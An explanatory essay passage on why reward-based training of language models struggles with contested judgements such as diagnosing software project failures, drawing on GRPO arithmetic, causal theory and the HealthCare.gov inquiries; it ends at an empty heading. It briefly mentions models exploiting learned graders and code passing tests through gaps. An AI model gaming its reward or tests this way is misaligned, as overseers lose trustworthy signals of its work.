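# Why reward functions struggle with contested judgements, such as why a software project failed

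## How training by reward works, and why a failed project is a hard case

Training by reward, which researchers call reinforcement learning, improves an AI system through practice. The system attempts a task many times, a rule called the reward function gives each attempt a numerical score, and training adjusts the system to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers apply this method to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, after the models have learned to write by predicting the next word across a huge body of text.

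The method has worked very well in mathematics and programming. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose accuracy on a demanding American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The model had no worked examples of human reasoning to copy, and its reward depended only on whether its final answer and layout were correct.

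A program can check whether the answer to a maths contest problem is right, but much skilled work cannot be checked this way. When a large software project fails, several things have usually gone wrong together, nobody can run the project again with one of them changed, and people who know the case well may draw different lessons from it. One can argue that training by reward will therefore not produce skilled judgement about failure, even if it works well for maths. Whether that argument holds depends on details of how the training works.

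### One group of attempts

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the scheme that much current training follows. Verma (2026) describes the training loop in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook. The trainer draws a batch of questions, and the current model writes a group of complete attempts at each one. The reward function scores every attempt, and the trainer compares each score with the average for its group. The trainer then changes the model's parameters so that the words in above-average attempts become more probable and the words in below-average attempts become less probable. A cap, typically around 20%, limits how far one step can shift those probabilities. The updated model then attempts the next batch of questions. Guo and colleagues used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step and ran 10,400 steps, for a total of more than five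 million attempts.

The comparison within a group produces a number called the advantage:

advantage = (score of the attempt − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

If four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 1, their mean is 0.5. Every score is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the mean, is also 0.5. Dividing each score's difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1, so training makes the two right answers more likely and the two wrong ones less likely. If only one of the four had been right, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The success would then get an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

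If all four attempts score the same, whether all 1 or all 0, every score equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model does not change. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved an exact version of this for right-or-wrong scoring. If *k* attempts out of *G* are right, the update is a contrast between the right attempts and the wrong ones, multiplied by the group's standard deviation, √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G*. This multiplier is largest for an even split and zero for a unanimous group. Using recorded solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. The training system in *DAPO* (2025) discards such groups and keeps sampling until the batch contains only mixed ones.

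Training by reward strengthens what a model already does some of the time. In one of his early runs, Verma gave a model a task it could never do. The reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps, and the model learned nothing because there was no success to make more likely.

"Disagreement" has two meanings here. When writers on GRPO say that a group must "disagree" for learning to happen, they mean that the same rule must give different attempts different scores. In a dispute about a failed project, different people would give the same attempt different scores. The formula above takes one number per attempt, so somebody has to turn any such dispute into a number, or ignore it, before using the formula.

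The arithmetic of training is the same whatever the scores measure. A reward function that counted commas would train a model to write commas, and nothing in the training run would look wrong. When people say that attempts at a task "can be scored", they mean that better work gets higher scores.

### Where the numbers come from

The simplest source of reward is an automatic check. For mathematics, Guo and colleagues had the model put its final answer in a marked box, where a program compared it with the known answer. For programming problems, they ran the model's code against a prepared set of test cases. Researchers call this kind of reward a verifiable reward. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, for training on such rewards, and replaced the learned grader in an existing training recipe with a checking function. Andrej Karpathy, a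 co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in a review of 2025 that RLVR had become the "de facto new major stage" in building a language model (excerpted in Willison, 2025).

The learned grader that *Tulu 3* replaced is called a reward model, and training against one is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People say which of two answers to the same question they prefer. The reward model, which is separate from the model being trained, learns to predict those preferences, and its predictions serve as the scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains the usual statistical assumption that each answer has a hidden score *r*, and that the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores.

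P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that scores one point higher than the other has about a 73% chance. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Because comparisons determine only the gaps between scores, a reward model ranks answers without establishing that any of them is good. Liu and colleagues describe the preference data as noisy, subjective and different from one annotator to the next.

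A language model can also do the grading itself, as an AI judge, often using a rubric, which is a weighted list of criteria. Guo and colleagues used a judge indirectly, to train a reward model for questions with no checkable answer. They had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare pairs of answers, four times per pair and in random order. They kept the pairs with a clear winner and trained the reward model on 66,000 of them. Reward models, AI judges, rubrics and stand-in measurements all count as substitute graders when developers use them on work whose quality can't be checked directly.

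In a November 2025 post that Willison also quoted, Karpathy listed three conditions for a task to suit this kind of practice. The environment has to be resettable, so that a new attempt can start from scratch; efficient, so that many attempts are practical; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each attempt. Karpathy thinks verifiability is now the best single predictor of what AI systems will do well. An O'Reilly article also quotes him as saying that this is why language models have such a jagged profile of strengths and weaknesses. The article supports the idea but warns that verification may turn out to be harder than training the models.

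### Three things "objective" can mean

People in the field often explain the difference between these rewards by calling some of them objective. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told Patel in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that mathematics and coding have "objective rewards", while RLHF has "more subjective" ones. Guo and colleagues say that running code against test cases gives "objective feedback". The researcher Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists "objective truth" first among the properties that make a task verifiable, and defines it as "everyone agrees what good solutions are".

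Wei's gloss is about people, whereas the test cases are a matter of machinery. At least three separate properties go by the one word.

- A reward is **fixed in advance** if somebody settled the scoring rule before the attempts came in.
- It is **computed without judgement** if applying the rule calls for nobody's opinion of quality, whether a person's or a model's.
- It is **accepted by everyone concerned** if the people with a stake in the work agree that a higher score means better work.

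A reward that counts the words in a report has the first two properties, because any computer can apply it, but it lacks the third, because no reader of reports would accept it. A software test suite normally has the first two as well and comes much closer to the third, but doesn't fully meet it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that incorrect code can pass its tests by exploiting gaps in them. A programmer who saw that happen would not agree that the code had earned full marks.

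A verdict can also require judgement without being contested. In a 2026 talk listed by AI Engineer, a conference organiser, Will Brown discusses cases where a person can look back at what an AI system did and recognise good or bad work, but could not have written a complete scoring rule beforehand. Everyone concerned might still accept the verdict in such a case.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) credits RLVR with eliminating the subjectivity of RLHF. RLVR does replace the annotators' preferences with a program, but people can still disagree with what the program rewards. For example, a city could use a program to reward every report that names the same main cause as the official inquiry did. Anyone who thought the inquiry was mistaken would think the reward was mistaken too.

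### The billing project

An invented example helps show where each kind of reward stops working. A city commissions a new billing system, which collapses at launch. Three things had happened: (A) the law fixed the launch date; (B) the city changed its requirements late in the work; and (C) the project team cut testing short. Because the example is invented, we can give it a rule that no real project comes with: the system fails if A holds together with either B or C. The fixed date alone would have done no harm. The people in the city do not know this rule and have only a single failure and their records of it to learn from.

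A model could take on four different tasks in this story, and they get steadily harder to check.

Fixing a bug can meet all of Karpathy's conditions. Suppose the system bills a household twice when it moves in the middle of a month. A test can create such a household, run the billing and count the bills. It gives a result in seconds and can run on thousands of attempted repairs.

The next task is a forecast. Some months before launch, the model reads the project's documents and gives the probability that the system will collapse. This probability can be scored after launch without anyone judging the model's reasoning. But the outcome takes months to arrive, and each project provides only one. Someone must also decide beforehand what counts as a collapse, which is easy for a system that sends out no bills and harder for one that gets a tenth of them wrong.

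The third task is to diagnose why the project failed, including which causes mattered and how much. Parts of the diagnosis can be checked. If the model writes that testing took three weeks when the plan allowed ten, that claim can be compared with the schedule. It is harder to check how much each cause mattered. The contractor's engineers might blame the late changes, the finance office that asked for those changes might blame the thin testing, and the project manager might blame the date. They could all accept every entry in the project's records and still disagree, and part of their disagreement may be about what it means to call something a cause.

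Diagnosing the billing project's failure clearly meets only some of Karpathy's conditions. Writing diagnoses is resettable and efficient, because a model can start afresh each time and produce a thousand in an afternoon. But nobody can reset the project itself. The city cannot relaunch with full testing and the same late changes to see what happens, and without such a rerun the developers have no obvious automatic way to score the diagnoses.

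The lesson, a recommendation for future projects, is the hardest part to check. "Do not write launch dates into law" depends on a diagnosis, a claim about projects that have not started yet, and a view about whether the benefits of flexible dates outweigh their drawbacks. Wei gives the comparable example of a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence, though finding out whether it benefits people in general takes years. Organisations struggle to draw lessons even when no AI is involved. *Learning From Software Failures* (2025), a study of software engineers, reports that fragmented documentation and weak enforcement of process undermine attempts to learn from failures systematically.

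### The argument, premise by premise

The case against training by reward as a route to skilled diagnosis can now take an exact form.

1. Reward training builds a skill only where attempts can be scored.
2. The facts alone do not settle which causes of a failure mattered most.
3. Informed people disagree about this by more than carelessness explains.
4. No single score does justice to their disagreement.
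5. Later outcomes are too few, too slow and too dependent on luck to serve as the score instead.
6. Substitute graders fail when developers train a model against them.
7. Skill from checkable tasks does not carry over well enough to diagnosis.

If all seven are true, training by reward will not make a model good at explaining why projects like the city's fail.

Premises 2 to 4 are meant to rule out scoring diagnoses directly, as one can score a mathematics answer against a known solution. Premises 5 and 6 are meant to rule out two substitutes, which are grading diagnoses by how well later projects go and grading them with a rubric or an AI judge. Premise 7 addresses the hope that a model trained only on things like bugs and contest problems will also get better at diagnosis, which researchers call transfer. Because each premise rules out a different approach, the argument is only as strong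 as the weakest of them. If substitute graders fail only after long training, say, or if half of the skill transfers, it follows that progress on diagnosis will lag behind progress on code, not that it will never come.

Some people who build these systems have already taken positions on parts of this argument. Guo and colleagues come close to asserting the sixth premise. They write that dependable reward models are hard to build for tasks such as writing, and that a model in training may find shortcuts that exploit a learned grader, so they used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in their final stage. Amodei rejects the seventh premise, telling Patel that he already sees "substantial generalization" from tasks that can be verified to tasks that cannot. But he also said that his remaining doubt about the next ten years concerns tasks that are hard to verify, such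 as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

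## What it means to say that something caused a failure

Premise 2 is that the facts alone do not determine which causes of a failure mattered most. The people in the city might disagree only because they don't know the rule behind the collapse. A fairer test is to tell them the rule, which is that the system collapses when A (the fixed date) is combined with either B (the late changes) or C (the thin testing), and see whether they still disagree.

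### Where the but-for test breaks

The simplest way to decide whether something was a cause is to ask whether the result would have happened without it. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, describes this as the standard "but-for" test used in law. In the case of the billing system, only the fixed date passes this test. Without it, the system would have worked, because late changes and thin testing do no harm without a fixed date. Removing only the late changes or only the cut in testing would not have prevented the collapse, because the fixed date and the remaining factor would have been enough to make the system fail.

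Under the but-for test, neither the city's changes nor the team's thin testing counts as a cause, yet the launch would have gone well if neither had happened. When either of two factors would have been enough to cause a failure, removing only one doesn't change the outcome, so neither passes the test. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give the example of an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, every vote for the winner passes the test, but if the candidate wins 11–0, none does, because changing any single vote would not have changed the result.

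B and C pass the test as a pair, but the pair also passes with an irrelevant factor added, such as the colour of the city's logo. We therefore need some way to exclude such factors.

### Mackie's sufficient sets

In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), the philosopher J. L. Mackie considers a house fire that experts trace to a short circuit. The short circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the fire. It was not sufficient by itself, since the fire also needed something flammable nearby and no working sprinkler. It was also not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could have started one. Mackie called this an *inus* condition, an **i**nsufficient but **n**ecessary part of a condition that is itself **u**nnecessary but **s**ufficient.

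The billing project has two such sets, A with B and A with C, and neither contains anything superfluous. All three events are therefore inus conditions, but the logo is not. The date (A) is in both sets, so it is also necessary.

Mackie thought that people who say "X caused the result" often claim more than this. They claim that X was at least an inus condition, that X and the rest of its set occurred, and that no sufficient set without X was complete on that occasion. The late changes fail the last condition, because the date and the thin testing formed a complete set without them. The thin testing fails it in the same way. The date meets it, as does the injury in one of Mackie's examples, which left a cricketer unable to bat or to take a vital catch. Either loss would have cost his team the match, and we still say that his injury caused the defeat.

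Mackie gave no verdict on events in the position of B and C. He thought that if lightning and a burning cigarette set fire to the same straw at the same moment, our ordinary concept of a cause does not deal clearly with the case, and we are free to decide whether to add a rule that counts both as causes. This supports the premise quite directly, because nobody in his example is missing any facts.

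### Halpern and Pearl's definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl tried to write such a rule. Their definition starts from a model, which is a list of variables with equations showing how each depends on the others. The billing project needs only one equation, failure = A and (B or C). In the original version, an event is a cause of a result if it meets three conditions.

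1. The event and the result both happened.
2. We can suppose some of the other variables to be different, and under that supposition the result depends on the event. With the event in place, the result must still occur under the supposition, even if we return variables on the path from the event to the result to their actual values.
3. No part of the event is surplus.

If the team had tested fully, the system would have failed with the late changes and worked without them, so the late changes were a cause. Likewise, if there had been no late changes, the system would have failed with thin testing and worked with full testing, so the thin testing was also a cause. The date counts as a cause without any such supposition. The original definition therefore gives three causes, while the but-for test gave one.

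Halpern's 2015 version is stricter. It lets us hold other variables only at their actual values, so we can no longer suppose that the team tested fully. Neither the late changes nor the thin testing is then a cause by itself, but the two together form a single cause. The date is a separate cause. Halpern wrote that he knew of no convincing way to show that any definition is the "right" one, and that the best he could hope for was to show that a definition is useful.

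The answer also depends on how much detail the model contains. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. In a model that includes only who threw, the two throws have the same status. If the model also includes whose rock hit the bottle, only Suzy's throw is a cause. Suppose the log of the city's system shows that an error from the late changes stopped the first billing run at nine in the morning, and that faults which full testing would have caught would otherwise have stopped it at noon. The original rule still holds, but once the model includes the log, the late changes are a cause and the thin testing is not. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, accept that every causal claim is relative to a model. They regard this as an advantage, because people can then argue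 about which model represents the situation better. In this version of the story, people who disagreed about B and C could settle the matter by reading the log.

### Four ways to share out the blame

A diagnosis should also give some idea of how much each cause mattered. Chockler and Halpern turned the original definition into a number, the degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (*k* + 1)

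Here *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the result depended on the event. The collapse depends on the date with nothing else changed, so *k* is 0 and the date's degree is 1. It would depend on the late changes only if testing had been full, so *k* is 1 and their degree is 1/2. The thin testing's degree is also 1/2. In the 11–0 election, five other votes must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

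These numbers are not shares, and in the billing project they add up to 2. The usual way to get shares that add up to 1 is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. The calculation starts with a project that has none of the three events and adds them one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, the event that makes the project fail gets all the blame. An event's share is the fraction of orders in which it gets the blame.

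| Order in which the events are added | Event that tips the project into failure |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

Adding the date causes the failure in four of the six orderings, and adding each of the other two events causes it in one, so the shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The Banzhaf index is similar but counts combinations instead of orderings. The other two events can combine in four ways (neither, one, the other, or both), and adding the date causes failure in three of them. Adding the late changes or the thin testing causes failure in only one of the four combinations of the remaining two events.

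| Measure | A: fixed date | B: late changes | C: thin testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Banzhaf index | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |

A developer who wants to reward "correct shares of blame" has to choose a row first, and the choice can reverse the direction of training. For example, one attempt might put all the blame on the date, while another gives half to the date and a quarter to each of the other events. If the reward is higher when the three shares are closer to the chosen row, each attempt's total error is the sum of its three differences from that row. Against the but-for row, the total errors are 0 and 1, so the first attempt gets the higher reward. Against the Shapley row, they are 2/3 and 1/3, so the second does. If these two attempts form a group, the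 advantage formula gives the first +1 and the second −1 under the but-for row, and the reverse under the Shapley row.

Mathematics can narrow the choice of how to divide blame, but only after somebody has decided what properties the division should have. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) proposes three requirements for dividing a group's blame: all of it must go to members of the group, renaming the members must not change anything, and a monotonicity condition must tie each member's blame to that member's contribution. Only the Shapley value meets all three. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) added a requirement that nobody should get more blame for switching to a better way of acting. The Shapley value fails this requirement. A measure that amounts to the but-for test meets it, but can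 leave much of a failure unassigned when people needed to coordinate. The Banzhaf index can assign more blame in total than there is failure to explain, as in the table. Researchers have not agreed on a single approach since. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) discusses Shapley-based schemes alongside several rival accounts that define responsibility differently.

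*From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) suggests that a responsibility value may mean little in itself but can still rank events by causal relevance. All four rows of the table rank the date first and the other two events equal, so a reward for the right order would not depend on which row was used. A different measure can still change that order. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) adapts the degree of responsibility to groups, scoring each member by the size of the smallest responsible group it belongs to. If the groups are the billing project's two sufficient sets, all three events get 1/2, because the date gets no extra credit for belonging to both.

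Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame for an action as the expected degree of responsibility, given what the person believed before acting. Suppose the project manager understood the rule when she cut the testing, and thought there was a 50% chance of late changes. Her degree of responsibility would be 1/2 if the changes came and 1 if they didn't, so her degree of blame is 3/4. If she had no idea that cutting the testing could make the launch fail, her degree of blame is 0. A lawyer might reply that she should have known. Chockler and Halpern note that legal theories differ over whether blame should depend on what a person believed or on what they should have believed.

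### Why people name one cause

All four measures rank the date first, but many people looking at the billing project would name the thin testing. People rarely list everything that contributed to an event. They say that a spark caused a fire and treat the oxygen as background. The philosopher David Lewis dismissed this habit as "invidious discrimination" and did not analyse it further. The legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed that people's causal judgements depend on how normal each condition is.

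Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, developed this idea with experiments. In one they report, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, leaving her with none when she needs to write down a message. The department allows assistants, but not professors, to take pens. On a scale from 1 to 7, people's agreement that the professor caused the problem averaged 5.2, compared with 2.8 for the assistant.

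Hitchcock and Knobe tested whether people were just blaming the professor and calling it causation. Their study had 3,422 participants and included cases where nobody deserves blame. In one, a machine short-circuits when a red wire and a black wire touch the battery at the same time, and only the black wire is supposed to touch it. Agreement that the red wire caused the short circuit averaged 4.9, compared with 2.7 for the black wire. The 327 participants who were philosophy professors or had doctorates in philosophy showed the same pattern.

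Hitchcock and Knobe think this habit is useful because it directs attention to what is most worth changing. Stopping the professor from breaking the rule is a better remedy than stopping the assistant from following it, though either would have left one more pen. The habit also allows people's values to affect their causal judgements. Hitchcock and Knobe cite an experiment in which supporters and opponents of abortion rights made different causal judgements about acts intended to end a pregnancy.

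In the billing project, launching on a date set by law breaks no norm, but skipping planned tests does, which would explain why people blame the skipped tests rather than the deadline. It is harder to predict whether they will blame the skipped tests or the late changes. Woodward reports in *What Explains Causal Selection?* that when two factors were both needed, people favoured the abnormal one as the cause, but when either alone would have been enough, they favoured the more normal one.

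### The lawyer and the engineer

Suppose the city's lawyer and the contractor's engineer both accept the rule and every entry in the records. The lawyer compares the billing system with other city systems that had legal launch dates and worked. Those projects had stable requirements and full testing, so she concludes that the late changes and thin testing made the difference. She thinks the city should freeze requirements early and pay contractors only when they finish testing. The engineer compares the billing system with his own earlier projects that also had late changes or thin testing but worked. Those projects could postpone their launches, so he concludes that the fixed date made the difference and that the law should leave room for delay.

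They differ in what Mackie called the *causal field*, the range of cases within which a cause has to make a difference. He held that a causal claim is always relative to such a field. If we ask why a man developed skin cancer now and not earlier, the answer may be his exposure to radiation. But if we ask why he developed it when other men with the same exposure did not, radiation can't be the answer, because they were all exposed. The lawyer's field contains only projects with fixed dates, so for her the date cannot be the cause.

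Neither the lawyer nor the engineer has made a mistake, and either one's lesson would have saved the launch. But the city gives up the freedom to change its mind late if it follows the lawyer's lesson, and residents may wait longer for a system the law had promised them if it follows the engineer's. No one can tell from the records of the collapse which drawback is worth accepting.

### The launch nobody saw

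So far everyone has known the rule. In a real project nobody does, and the facts needed to work it out are partly missing. The statistician Paul Holland gave the difficulty a name. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, writes the effect of a treatment *t*, compared with an alternative *c*, on a single unit *u* as a difference between two outcomes:

effect on *u* = *Y*ₜ(*u*) − *Y*꜀(*u*)

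For the billing project, *t* means going ahead with the late changes, *c* means going ahead without them, and *Y* is 1 if the system collapses and 0 if it works. The city observed *Y*ₜ, which was 1. It will never observe *Y*꜀, because the same project cannot go ahead both with and without the changes. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

Holland described two ways around the problem, both of which rest on assumptions that nobody can test. One is to assume a unit behaves the same way each time. This is reasonable for a light switch, which we can flick on and off, but not for a pupil who has already spent a year on a new arithmetic course. Software is more like the switch. Engineers can take the version that collapsed, remove the code for the late changes and run it again on the same bills. This shows what the code would have done without the changes, but not what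 the team would have done with the weeks it spent writing them, which matters more for diagnosing the project.

The other way is to compare many units and estimate an average effect. An average can be right and still mislead about a single case. If a hundred projects follow the billing rule, all with fixed dates, and half of them cut their testing, those fifty fail with or without late changes, while the rest fail only if they have late changes. Late changes therefore raise the overall failure rate from 50% to 100%, but they had no effect on the billing project, where the team had cut the testing. The average is also hard to estimate, because nobody assigns late changes to projects at random, and the projects that have them may have been confused from the start.

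### Cook against the root cause

In *How Complex Systems Fail*, the physician Richard Cook (1998) calls it "fundamentally wrong" to attribute an accident to a "root cause", although organisations often ask investigations to find one. He argues that hospitals, power stations and similar systems have so many layers of defence that no single fault can bring them down. A catastrophe happens when several small faults combine, each of them necessary but sufficient only in combination. Such systems always contain some of these faults, which people treat as minor until an accident. Cook thinks people look for a root cause because of a social need to blame something specific.

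Cook also thought the search for a root cause does practical harm. Knowing how things ended makes the warning signs look more obvious than they were, so investigators judge the people involved too harshly. Remedies then block the last step before the accident, but that exact accident was already unlikely to happen again because the mixture of hidden faults keeps changing. The new safeguards also make the system more complicated.

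The software engineering blog post *each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012) applies the argument to outages. It suggests that people still settle on one cause because engineers who are uncomfortable talking about mistakes want the investigation to end, and because the whole story is too complicated to keep in one's head.

Cook is partly persuasive about the billing project. If an inquiry named thin testing as the root cause, the city would buy more testing, but its next project could still fail from the date and late changes alone. But his formula doesn't quite fit, since neither the late changes nor the thin testing was necessary. His argument also shows less than he wanted, because several causes can act together without mattering equally. The date scores higher than either of the other causes on every measure in the table.

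### What the facts do settle

A defender of training by reward can say that these puzzles come from an example designed to produce them. Many failures are simpler. If a website stops at midnight because its security certificate has expired, and works again as soon as an engineer renews it, the expiry caused the outage under any of the definitions above. Halpern proved that a single event that passes the but-for test is a cause under all three versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition, and he thought such cases were arguably the most common. Cook could rightly answer that the missing reminder was also necessary for the outage, but this only adds a second cause.

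The facts also rule out many diagnoses. A report that blames a strike is false if there was no strike, and one that blames the logo is false because the logo made no difference in any combination of events. Even in the billing project, the rule proves that a lawyer would be wrong to tell a court that full testing alone would have saved the launch. A model would learn something about diagnosis from a reward function that only penalised errors like these.

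Woodward replies more generally that although norms influence which cause people single out, this does not make causal claims as a whole subjective. When two children throw rocks at a bottle and one rock breaks it before the other arrives, people give the throw that broke it the highest possible rating as a cause and the other a rating of zero. Early experiments suggest that how often either child throws rocks does not affect these ratings. When people select among real causes, they usually have a goal, such as finding the best place to intervene. We can judge how well their choice serves that goal, and Woodward thinks people sometimes choose badly by their own standards.

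Stating the goal removes much of the trouble. If the city wants to know which single change would have saved this launch, the but-for test is the right measure, and the answer is the date. If it wants to divide a bill for damages so that the parts add up to the whole, the Shapley value is a reasonable choice. A developer can write the purpose into the task and reward the answer that fits it, which fixes the scoring rule in advance. A program could then apply that rule wherever the developer knows the true causes, as in benchmarks whose makers plant the faults.

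Premise 2 is therefore true only of the question as literally worded. The facts alone do not settle which causes "mattered most". The question can have a correct answer once someone specifies what the answer is for and which cases to compare, though with real projects the evidence may be too limited to find it. The lawyer and the engineer would still want the task to specify different purposes, and the facts of the collapse do not determine which purpose to use. How much this matters for training depends on how much informed people disagree when they judge the same failure.

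## How far informed people disagree about why projects fail

Premise 3 is that informed people disagree about why projects fail, and that carelessness doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Some of the disagreement is about whether a project failed at all.

### Whether the project failed at all

In 1999 Kurt Linberg published a case study of a software project that went far over budget and took about twice as long as planned. By the usual measures it was a failure, but most of the developers he interviewed thought it was the most successful project they had ever worked on. The product worked, the technical problems had been hard, and they had liked the small team that solved them.

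The best-known statistics on software failure come from the CHAOS reports of the Standish Group, a research firm. Standish counts a project as successful only if it finishes on time and on budget with all the features first specified. Laurenz Eveleens and Chris Verhoef argued in 2010 that this rule measures how closely a project matched its first forecast rather than how good it was. Only overruns count against a project, so an organisation can raise its success rate by padding its estimates. When Eveleens and Verhoef applied the rule to real forecasts, an organisation that habitually overestimated its costs had a very high success rate.

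Standish's rule is fixed in advance and anyone can apply it without judgement, but the people concerned don't all accept it. A developer who used it to choose failures for a model to diagnose would include Linberg's project and leave out a useless system that stayed within a generous budget.

### One launch, three investigations

People can agree that the launch of HealthCare.gov failed and still disagree about whether the whole project did. Americans in 36 states were supposed to use the website to buy health insurance under the Affordable Care Act. It opened on 1 October 2013, outages began within two hours, and only six people managed to choose a plan that day. By the end of the first enrolment period the following March, 5.4 million had chosen one.

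The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, published its findings the next summer. GAO's *Healthcare.gov* (2014) examined one contract and two task orders that were central to the site. The review by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, HHS OIG (2017), was broader. It covered five years of the project and drew on thousands of documents and interviews with 86 officials, staff and contractors. Three weeks after the launch, the government's chief technology officer recruited engineers from leading technology firms to help repair the site, and the inspector general's staff recorded some of their views.

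| Who | What they blamed most | What they recommended |
|---|---|---|
| GAO | Poor planning and oversight; for the rising costs and delays, mainly changing requirements | Five steps in contract management, such as written acquisition strategies and board approval before development proceeds |
| HHS OIG | The absence of clear leadership | Ten lessons, including a single project leader and a readiness to hear bad news |
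| Outside engineers | Defects in the code, and no way to see whether the whole site was working | Monitoring tools, and repairing the existing code instead of starting again |

The real project had the same three problems as the billing project. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, never seriously considered moving the launch date. It was still changing its requirements well into 2013, and it never completed an end-to-end test of the system. Unlike in the billing project, nobody has the rule that connects these events to the collapse.

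### Facts, emphasis and purpose

Some of the disagreements about HealthCare.gov were factual, and documents can settle them. Some CMS staff and contractors believed that a statute fixed the launch date, but HHS OIG points out that the statute required only that insurance coverage begin by 1 January 2014. GAO traces the October launch date to a rule that the health department itself proposed in 2011. A diagnosis that blamed Congress for the date would be wrong and would suggest the wrong remedy.

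Another dispute was about the login system, where the first bottleneck appeared. QSSI, the contractor that built it, said it had expected people to be able to browse insurance plans without an account, and had planned for less traffic. QSSI thought CMS had made things worse by postponing the browsing tool. CMS officials said the tool would have required an account anyway. A written specification could show whether the tool would have required an account, but not what anyone had told QSSI.

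People also disagreed about who had been in charge of the contractors. According to Nextgov's *IG details fundamental flaws in HealthCare.gov IT acquisition* (2015), a former chief information officer of CMS told investigators that the agency saw CGI Federal, which built the main part of the system, as the lead contractor. The company did not see itself that way. CMS's technical leaders believed that CMS was coordinating the contractors. This disagreement was probably one of the causes of the failure.

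The choice of database is harder to judge. CMS told CGI Federal to use a product called MarkLogic, although CGI Federal had warned that it lacked experience with it. Staff at both CMS and CGI Federal later said the product had caused problems throughout the work. But staff at CMS and MarkLogic also said CGI Federal never kept enough experts on the job. QSSI, which used the same product and did hire enough experts, did not report the same trouble. This is only weak evidence for the staffing explanation, because QSSI was building a different system. Perhaps neither an unfamiliar database nor a shortage of experts would have done much harm alone. If so, CGI Federal can blame the database while CMS blames the staffing, without either getting a fact wrong.

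Other disagreements are about emphasis. GAO attributed the delays and rising costs primarily to changing requirements, while HHS OIG called the lack of leadership the most critical problem. Both agencies described both problems, and the two are probably connected. Several CMS staff told HHS OIG that a stronger leader could have ruled out further changes after a certain point. On that account, weak leadership let the requirements keep changing, which delayed the work. A reward function that accepted only one main cause would mark one of these two careful federal investigations wrong for emphasizing a different step in the same sequence of causes.

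The largest differences come from the reports' purposes. Members of Congress had asked GAO to look at the contracts, so GAO recommended steps that contract officials could take. The effect is even clearer within the inspector general's office, which also published narrower reports on the same project and gave different answers because it had asked different questions. HHS OIG's *Federal Marketplace* found fault with how CMS planned and awarded the contracts, while HHS OIG's *CMS Did Not Always Manage and Oversee Contractor Performance* found fault with how CMS supervised the contractors afterwards.

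The engineers needed to get the site working by the end of November, so they looked for whatever was bringing it down. Their diagnosis was the only one of the three that anyone could test quickly. The site was working 42% of the time in early November and over 90% of the time by the end of the month. This is good evidence that they had found real faults, but weak evidence that the technical faults mattered more than the management, since the government had also appointed a new project leader, hired a company to coordinate the contractors and added computing capacity. One CMS official thought the agency had needed "an organizational surge" rather than a technological one.

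None of GAO's five recommendations or the ten lessons covers how to set a launch date. The inspector general's staff listed the fixed deadline among the circumstances that made failure likely, separately from the "missteps". Hitchcock and Knobe's experiments would predict this, because keeping to an announced date breaks no norm.

The officials and their auditors also agreed on a good deal. The health department fully accepted four of GAO's five recommendations, and CMS accepted the inspector general's lessons. The department partly rejected the fifth recommendation, which concerned the cost of a replacement contract that had grown from $91 million to more than $175 million. The department said the growth came from new requirements, and GAO replied that $30 million of it was for finishing the original work. But lessons such as clear leadership are easy to agree on, because nobody has to give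 anything up to accept them. The lawyer and the engineer in the billing project would both accept them and still disagree about whether the law should set launch dates.

### What teams make of their own failures

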